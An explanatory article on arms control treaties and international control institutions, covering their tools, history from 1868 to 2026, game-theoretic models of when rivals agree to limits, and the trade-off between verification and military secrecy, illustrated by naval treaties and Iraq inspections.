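# Arms control treaties and international institutions for catastrophic technologies, and whether states are losing the capacity to create them

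## What arms control treaties and control institutions are

Arms control is any agreed limit on the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons, including a full ban. The term covers a 1922 treaty on battleships, the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the 2010 ceiling on Russian and US nuclear warheads. Many such agreements concern catastrophic technologies, which are those whose use, accident or spread could kill on a very large scale. States usually write the limits into treaties, which are legally binding. They also make informal agreements, such as joint declarations and codes of conduct, which are not legally binding. For example, in 1992 the parties to a treaty on tanks and aircraft in Europe added ceilings on troop numbers in a separate document. *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a reference list from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),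 describes that document as only politically binding.

Scholars often use a wider definition. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit its violence, or cut the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* starts from that definition and finds about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The figure includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

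A control institution is a standing international body with powers over a dangerous technology, such as inspection, licensing or ownership. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Political scientists use "institution" more loosely. Vaynman counts any written agreement that sets rules of behaviour, whether or not it has a staff. The biological weapons ban meets this definition, but its permanent office is a three-person unit in Geneva that helps members exchange information and recruit new parties. The office is not a control institution because it has no power to inspect anyone.

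### Four tools

The most familiar tool is a cap on how many of a weapon each state may hold. New START, the 2010 treaty between Russia and the United States, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. How well a cap works depends largely on what it counts. The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls this a glaring lapse, because both sides could multiply their warheads without breaking the limit. Later treaties closed the gap by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher.

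A ban removes a whole class of weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them. Bans differ in what they prohibit. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and some states joined while reserving a right to use them in retaliation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and outlawed the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its drafters had to define these weapons by purpose, since the same microbe can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Biology is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

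Under non-proliferation rules, states accept that some of them have a weapon and try to stop others from getting it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises only five nuclear weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations towards disarmament.

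International ownership or licensing is the most ambitious and rarest tool. A control institution runs the dangerous activity itself or decides who may. In 1946 an American government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal argued that only an international agency could manage a technology as dual-use as atomic energy, but the agency was never created. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* contrasts the committee with a much larger group of American officials and experts who wanted to exploit their country's nuclear lead for as long as it lasted.

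Real treaties mix these tools, and some restrict a place or an activity rather than the weapons themselves. For example, the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and several test bans forbid nuclear explosions.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's wording and then adopt the text by voting, initialling or signing, according to a glossary from South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO. Some forums have a consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects.

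States then sign the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state which signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties under the treaty, and must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after its legislature approves the treaty. After that approval, the government must still deposit a document with the treaty's depositary, the state or official who keeps the original, or exchange documents with the other side if the treaty has only two parties. Russia and the United States both ratified START II, a 1993 treaty on nuclear missiles, but they never exchanged the documents and it never took effect. States generally have no deadline for ratifying. China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after it opened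 for signature in 1996, and at the start of 2023 neither had ratified it. A state that did not sign a treaty can usually join later in a single step, called accession.

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The drafters choose this threshold, and it can prevent a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors, and SIPRI counted eight that had not done so at the start of 2023. A 1925 convention on the arms trade never took effect even though it needed 14 ratifications and received 16, because many governments had made their consent conditional on that of others. The wait for entry into force varies widely. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty took 66 days from its signing in 1963, while a US-Soviet limit on the size of underground tests, signed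 in 1974, took until 1990.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether the parties to a treaty are complying with it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited sites for ten years after the missiles it banned were gone. States also rely on their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means, which work without help from the country under observation.

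The parties to most multilateral treaties meet at a review conference, commonly every five years. They can make major decisions there, as when the NPT's parties extended that treaty indefinitely in 1995. Reviews can also lapse, and the parties to the 1971 treaty on seabed weapons last held one in 1989.

Nearly all of these treaties contain a withdrawal clause, letting a party leave after giving notice. The usual condition is that extraordinary events have jeopardised the state's "supreme interests", which the state judges for itself. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice and the test-ban treaty six. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is stricter, since a party at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

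### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Schelling and Halperin explained why two hostile nuclear powers would cooperate. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces, they wrote that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to spend less and risk less in the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. None of these aims requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, noted that by some measures the level of armament might not fall. On Gallagher's reading, Schelling and Halperin cared most about whether each side's forces could survive an attack and strike back, because if both could, neither would gain by firing first.

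Two enemies can share those interests. Governments also have their own purposes for arms control, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) sorts into disarmament, stability and advantage. Each purpose follows from a different belief about what causes wars.

People who blame arms industries, military establishments and the attitudes they foster want treaties to bring about disarmament. They want to shrink arsenals and weaken the organisations behind them, and they accept modest treaties as steps towards this. Many of them praise the INF Treaty for abolishing a category of weapon, although it bound only two countries and did not cover missiles launched from sea or air.

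People who blame particular weapons for the risk of war want arms control to promote stability. A large land-based missile is a tempting target for other missiles like it, so in a crisis its owner may feel pressure to fire it before it is destroyed. A missile on a hidden submarine creates much less of this pressure. By the same logic, missile defenses are dangerous, since a country that could block retaliation might risk striking first. Maurer places Schelling and Halperin in this school.

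People who blame war on aggressive states want treaties to restrain those states and preserve the military advantage of countries content with the existing order. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, gave the United States a ten-to-six edge over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return, the United States promised not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. The treaty also served stability, because the limits on ships and bases together favoured the defender.

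Scholars dispute all three positions. Disarmament may remove the forces that deter an attack. Weapons do not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising ones. A treaty that seems to confer an advantage may only record a balance that already existed. Gallagher also criticises the stability school for treating political judgements about an adversary's intentions as technical facts. When the Reagan administration brought in different assumptions about Soviet leaders, the same language of stability was used to justify American superiority.

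Governments can sign a treaty without settling this argument. Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. In 1969 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system with a dozen major sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to outclass anything the Soviets could build. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted no such defences because they thought them destabilising. Then the Senate approved the first phase by a single tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest in the near future, so they too began to favour a strict treaty, but their aim was to hold the Soviets down to the same low level.

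The final text allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and gave both camps something they wanted. The stability camp got firm limits at once. The advantage camp kept the right to research new types of defence, though not to test them, and secured a withdrawal clause despite objections from the stability camp and the Soviet delegation. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty, because deep cuts in missiles looked feasible only while neither side had a missile shield. By the late 1990s many in the advantage camp thought the technology was ready, and in December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave.

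Maurer infers that the longest-lived agreements keep several constituencies satisfied, even if at different times. The ABM case supports this only for the American side, because his evidence comes largely from debates in Washington and he describes what is known of Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

### A chronology, 1868 to 2010

The main treaties appear below by year of signature. Most dates from 1925 onwards come from SIPRI.

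| Year | Agreement | Subject | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1868 | St Petersburg Declaration | Ban on small explosive bullets | 1868 |
| 1899 | Hague declarations | Gas shells, expanding bullets, bombs from balloons | 1900 |
| 1907 | Hague conventions | Laws of war, including limits on naval mines | 1910 |
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Battleship tonnage | 1923 |
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Use of chemical and biological weapons | 1928 |
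| 1930 | London Naval Treaty | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | 1930 |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | No military activity in Antarctica | 1961 |
| 1963 | Partial Test-Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests except underground | 1963 |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 1967 |
| 1967 | Treaty of Tlatelolco | Nuclear-free Latin America | 1968 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 |
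| 1971 | Seabed Treaty | No weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | 1972 |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Ban on biological weapons | 1975 |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | US and Soviet missile defences | 1972 |
| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | US and Soviet missile launchers | 1972 |
| 1974 | Threshold Test-Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1990 |
| 1977 | Enmod Convention | Hostile changes to the environment | 1978 |
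| 1979 | SALT II | US and Soviet missiles and bombers | Never |
| 1981 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Mines, incendiaries, undetectable fragments | 1983 |
| 1985 | Treaty of Rarotonga | Nuclear-free South Pacific | 1986 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 |
| 1990 | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, aircraft | 1992 |
| 1991 | START I | Cuts in US and Soviet strategic forces | 1994 |
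| 1992 | Open Skies | Unarmed observation flights | 2002 |
| 1993 | START II | Land-based missiles with several warheads | Never |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on chemical weapons | 1997 |
| 1995 | Treaty of Bangkok | Nuclear-free Southeast Asia | 1997 |
| 1996 | Treaty of Pelindaba | Nuclear-free Africa | 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |
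| 1997 | Mine Ban Convention | Anti-personnel mines | 1999 |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | Deployed US and Russian warheads | 2003 |
| 2006 | Treaty of Semipalatinsk | Nuclear-free Central Asia | 2009 |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Ban on cluster munitions | 2010 |
| 2010 | New START | US and Russian strategic forces | 2011 |

The entries cluster around 1899 to 1907, in the 1920s, from 1963 to 1979 and from 1987 to 1997, with none between 1930 and 1959. The list is a selection, far shorter than Vaynman's 225, so it shows when the main treaties were made but not how many treaties were made in each decade.

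States have made few new arms control treaties since 2010. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 set standards for exports of conventional weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) calls the only binding global treaty to outlaw them, was adopted in 2017 and took effect in 2021, but at the start of 2023 none of the five recognised nuclear weapon states had signed it. New START expired in February 2026 (SIPRI 2026). States made no such treaties for almost three decades after 1930 but then resumed, so the small number since 2010 could reflect either a lost capacity to make them or another pause.

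## When rival states agree to limit a weapon

Two rivals that both build up their arms can end up poorer but as evenly matched as before. The table below uses invented numbers to show why they do it anyway. Suppose that arming costs a state 1 unit, that being the only one to arm brings an advantage worth 3, and that being the only one to hold back loses 3. Each cell gives state A's result first and state B's second.

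| | B limits its arms | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A limits its arms** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

A does better by arming whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 0 if B holds back and −1 instead of −3 if B arms. The same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking its word.

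Repeating the choice can solve this problem. Suppose the two states choose every year, and B starts arming one year after A cheats. Compared with keeping the agreement, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so it is worse off overall by the fourth. If B takes three years to notice, A is not worse off until the tenth. A limit is therefore worth keeping when each side can detect cheating early and respond by arming too.

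According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister in 1921, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the United States would have to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan in the Pacific.

Among other simplifications, the table treats the rivals as equals, but real negotiators have to settle how much each side may keep. It also leaves out the drawbacks of monitoring. Egel and Vaynman (2021) stress in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that shared interest is often not enough for an agreement, because inspections that reveal cheating can also reveal military secrets.

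### Desirability and feasibility

Most weapons are never limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) study mainly older weapons to explain why some are. They consider arms control successful if it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, with or without a treaty. In their framework, success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is.

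The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Military value means how effective the weapon is, and whether it gives its owner a unique capability or a decisive advantage. Horribleness covers the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians, the risk of instability in a crisis and the threat to the social order. Medieval popes twice banned the use of crossbows against Christians, perhaps because a barely trained commoner could kill a knight with one, but armies adopted them anyway. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor. They use it to explain why states have kept nuclear weapons but mostly given up chemical weapons, which are less terrible.

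Feasibility has four parts:

- Clarity: whether the states share an understanding of exactly what is forbidden.
- Ability to comply: whether armed forces can follow the rule in the conditions of a real war.
- Verification: whether each state can tell that the others are complying.
- Number of states: how many must cooperate for the limit to work. Fewer is easier.

Scharre and Lamberth think it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements, and in their view fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies in wartime more than law does.

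Their appendix lists 44 attempts at control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It codes 29 as at least partly successful, including 14 as fully successful. Six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the outcome of three is unknown.

That tally doesn't mean the next treaty has a two-in-three chance of success. The table comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, for which he chose and coded the cases, and the paper then used the same history to support its criteria. Anyone who already knows that states kept a weapon may be inclined to rate its military value highly. The list also omits the many weapons that states never tried to limit. Its entries are uneven, since one combines six treaties on nuclear testing while the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two. Another entry is the Japanese shogunate's control of gun-making,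 which was domestic policy and involved no rival state. Some successes required states to give up little, since few governments had much use for weapons on the moon. The framework is more useful as a set of questions to ask about particular cases.

### Balloons, gas, submarines and lasers

In 1899 delegates at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. They did not yet know what aircraft could do, and feared attacks on undefended cities. A second conference renewed the lapsed ban in 1907 and also prohibited bombarding undefended towns by any means. Early in the First World War a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. German airships and aeroplanes later raided Britain 78 times.

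The rule on towns was hard to apply because it allowed some bombing. Factories and railways stood inside cities, and bombs often missed. Germany justified bombing Warsaw in 1939 by saying the city was defended. Britain and Germany still tried to spare each other's civilians until August 1940, when German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon stopped distinguishing between military targets and civilians.

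The 1899 declaration on asphyxiating gas had a different flaw, which was that it covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that this was legal, although it had already fired gas shells twice, to little effect. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later, and the two sides eventually fired 66 million gas shells.

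In the Second World War, the main powers held large stocks of poison gas but hardly used them on the battlefield. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned its use, but Scharre and Lamberth do not think the treaty was decisive. Commanders had learned that gas would bring retaliation and no great advantage. "No gas" was also what Schelling called a focal point, a line so simple that enemies can settle on it without talking. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with, and this supports the retaliation explanation. Comparing the two world wars cannot show whether the clearer line or the lower military value mattered more, because both had changed since 1914.

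Forces may abandon a rule if they cannot follow it and still fight effectively, as happened with submarines in the First World War. The law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to see its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for survivors. German captains still obeyed the rule at first. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their masters to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915. Three months later a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany turned to unrestricted attacks in 1917.

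Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rule that had already failed. In December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, asked much less of armies. It prohibits lasers intended to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily, so armies kept most of the military benefit. Because the ban depends on intent, its drafters also didn't have to predict how lasers would develop. Scharre and Lamberth code the ban as successful, but admit that it is not obvious why blinding is worse than killing. They also suspect that if armies accidentally blinded people while using lasers for other purposes,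 deliberate blinding would soon follow. Because armies had so little to gain from blinding lasers, it is hard to know how much the ban has restrained them.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 treaty on battleships is a harder test, because it limited the most prized weapons of the day. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States all had reasons to avoid a shipbuilding race after the First World War. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) put financial reasons first in *The Washington Naval Treaty*. France and Italy had war damage to repair, the United States was in recession, and voters blamed earlier arms races for the war.

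Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, began by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished and unfinished, totalling 846,000 tons, if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons.

The treaty's text, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), put these ceilings on the tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and of aircraft carriers:

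| State | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the last two figures work out at 1.67. The ceilings applied to replacements, so fleets did not match them at once. Britain, for example, at first kept 580,450 tons. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building a capital ship for ten years.

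The negotiators also wrote rules to prevent evasion. They defined a ship's displacement as its weight fully equipped but without fuel or reserve feed water, so that all five navies would measure ships the same way. A condemned ship had to be made unfit for combat within six months by removing its guns, ammunition and radio. Its owner then had another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship was.

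Much of the framework's checklist favoured this agreement. Only five states had to agree, the limits were numbers, and they applied in peacetime. The agreement needed no inspectors because battleships are hard to build in secret. Each of the three largest naval powers also got something it wanted. Japan accepted a smaller share in return for the American promise about Pacific bases, and Britain and Japan froze fortifications of their own. The same conference also produced two treaties on the politics of Asia and the Pacific.

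The treaty set no limit on the number of warships under 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, so competition moved to cruisers, which navies built right up to both figures. The American Pensacola class, as StMU Research Scholars describe it, displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. The treaty also sped up the development of the aircraft carrier, which would displace the battleship. Navies had nearly filled their battleship quotas but had most of their carrier quotas left, and the treaty let each party convert two hulls due for scrapping into large carriers. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

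A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to smaller ships but failed. France and Italy stayed away, and the United States, Britain and Japan could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did limit smaller ships, and it prolonged the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States and Britain could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, while all three could have 52,700 tons of submarines. A cap on the size of each destroyer stopped navies from passing off larger ships as destroyers.

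Japan still resented the ratio after these repairs. Any one party could end the Washington treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but the treaty would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. Hull (1934) expressed US regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

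The limits lapsed after 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States had signed a looser replacement that year, with a clause raising the limits if Japan stayed out. Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938, and Congress authorised another American carrier in 1938. Scharre and Lamberth fairly classify the naval treaties as short-lived, but for about 14 years five naval powers accepted limits on their main weapon and destroyed ships to comply.

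### Timing and unequal capabilities

Battleships were a familiar technology in 1922, so each government could estimate what it was giving up. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that new technologies are much harder to regulate because of uncertainty and inequality. Governments do not know what a new technology will do, whether it will work or what it will earn, so they cannot judge what they would lose by accepting a rule. A few states also own the technology at first and see mostly its benefits, while the rest see mostly its risks, so the two groups want opposite rules. The early result is usually weak, such as a declaration or guidelines.

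Both problems ease as knowledge and equipment spread, and stronger agreements become possible. But by then, industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, which Rabitz calls sociotechnical lock-in. States make the old voluntary rules binding but change little of their content.

His example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. A handful of industrialised countries and China dominate the research, and states have produced mostly non-binding guidance. His example of the late stage is nuclear power. Within a year of the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, states agreed two conventions, but these covered warning and assistance after an accident, not prevention. A 1994 convention turned existing voluntary safety standards into law but left oversight weak.

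Rabitz offers these cases as illustrations, and both depend on a guess about the stronger rules states would have written without obstacles. Both are also mainly civilian, and the record on weapons fits his theory only in part. The balloon ban of 1899 looks like a typical early rule, temporary and soon overtaken. The laser ban was also early, but it was binding and has lasted. The Washington treaty came late, when shipyards and admirals had strong reasons to defend the battleship, yet it still made deep cuts. Rabitz does allow for exceptions, especially where states can trade concessions on separate issues, and the bargain over ships and Pacific bases was close to such a trade.

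Unequal capabilities may also have an advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of states racing for a powerful and dangerous technology, in which each can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn that they are nearly level. Openness about capabilities lowers the overall risk, except where a small lead is likely to decide the race. The model is compatible with Rabitz's theory, because a wide gap can reduce competition while giving the leader little reason to sign a treaty.

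### Whether agreement requires good relations

Egel and Vaynman point out that rival states have signed agreements in good times and bad, although many analysts assume that rivals must first get along. SALT I in 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 came when relations were relatively warm, whereas negotiators worked on the INF Treaty of 1987 amid high tension. In their view, a state has to believe that its rival also stands to gain, but does not have to trust it.

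Known cheating did not prevent new deals either. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while that dispute was still open. Moscow did not address the violation until 1989.

The INF Treaty is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the politics had already shifted by the time it was signed. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders became less attached to secrecy in the mid-1980s, which made intrusive inspection easier to accept. Other cases are clearer evidence that hostile states can agree to limit a weapon. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1675, while France and the Holy Roman Empire were at war, they agreed not to use poisoned bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth count that agreement as a success.

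These examples show that rivals can agree to limit a weapon without having good relations. Hostility may still make a difference, but testing that would require comparing how often rivals reach agreement in tense and calm years. Hostility can also weaken a limit that already exists. The Washington treaty survived the ordinary rivalries of the 1920s, but Japan gave notice that it would leave three years after it invaded Manchuria, when its government would no longer accept a battle fleet three-fifths the size of America's.

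## Checking compliance without exposing military secrets

The simplest way for rivals to catch cheating early is to admit each other's inspectors. Inspectors cost little compared with armed forces, on which the world spent $2.7 trillion in 2016, yet rivals have seldom agreed to admit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this by a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring strong enough to reveal cheating may also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

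### A model of secret arming

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states in a dispute. B may arm, and A may monitor B. The game runs in rounds:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a settlement for that round. The costly action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
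3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An attempt may succeed or fail. Success becomes public at once, and A then has to offer B better terms.
4. If the attempt fails, A may or may not detect it. B can try again in the next round.

Without a deal, B arms. A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race, and both sides bear costs they could have avoided. B also keeps inspectors out. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B does this because openness would help A in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already takes for granted.

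Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a better settlement in return. If A catches B cheating, both go back to the situation without a deal. The simplest version has no inspections, so A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, and is less than 1.
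- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what the attempt costs B.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms.
- V is what B gets after A has caught it and the deal has collapsed.

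The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new arms minus their cost. The left-hand side is the most that B can lose by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and B loses that reward if it succeeds in arming, which reveals the arms, or if it tries, fails and gets caught.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 4. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31. If A detects one failed attempt in five (τ = 0.2), the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.252. This is less than the temptation, so B would cheat and no deal holds. With the same payoffs, a deal becomes possible once τ reaches about 0.27, which better satellites could achieve.

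The required level of detection depends heavily on the other numbers. If B were skilled enough to succeed twice as often (λ = 0.2), A would need a τ of about 0.68. If the new arms were worth half as much to B (W − V = 2), a τ of about 0.05 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a first bomb changes the balance of power more than a hundred-and-first.

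### When inspections are dangerous

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing else of military use, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. Even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, A would be no worse off with a deal than without one, and both would save money. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot on its own explain why states fail to agree.

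The difficulty arises when inspections also improve A's prospects in a conflict. A may then prefer to exploit what the inspectors have learned, and B may prefer to expel them and arm openly. A deal has to be worth at least as much to each side as these alternatives, which gives a second condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from a conflict after B has opened up. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace to both states, with each round worth 1. The left-hand side includes a 1 for the current round because B can break the deal only after accepting that round's settlement.

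To continue the example, suppose a conflict without inspections would be worth 8 to A and 1 to B, and that the new arms would raise B's share to 5. Peace is worth 10 in total, so the surplus is still 1 and W − V is still 4. The second condition holds only if X is at most about 8.66. Inspections that raised A's prospects from 8 to 8.5 would meet this condition, but if they raised A's prospects to 9, no settlement could satisfy both sides.

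A deal with inspections therefore needs enough access to deter B but not so much that it tempts A. How easily negotiators can find that level depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear bomb, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that a state could disguise as ordinary explosives testing at any of its military bases, so a ban on this work would open many more secret sites to inspectors. It also depends on the country, because a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants already has fewer secrets for inspectors to expose.

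The model leaves out false alarms and treats inspections as free. Coe and Vaynman also solved a version in which both states can arm and monitor each other. In that version, a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

They then looked for the trade-off in three settings: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They report that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending. That figure includes all the arming in these races, whether or not the trade-off caused it.

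### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and accept inspections by the IAEA and UNSCOM, a new UN commission. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that Iraq bore the burden of proof and that the Council made lifting sanctions conditional on disarmament.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein's rule. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam or his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors'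 latest request would endanger the regime.

They had grounds for concern. The United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a *Washington Post* report that American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, without telling UNSCOM. The Association also summarised other press reports that information gained through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had facilitated spying, and the US government denied misusing the commission (RFE/RL's *Iraq*, 1999).

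In principle, a third party such as UNSCOM can avoid the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets by reporting only whether a state is complying. Iraq's experience shows that this works only if the inspected state trusts the inspectors to keep its other secrets from its enemies.

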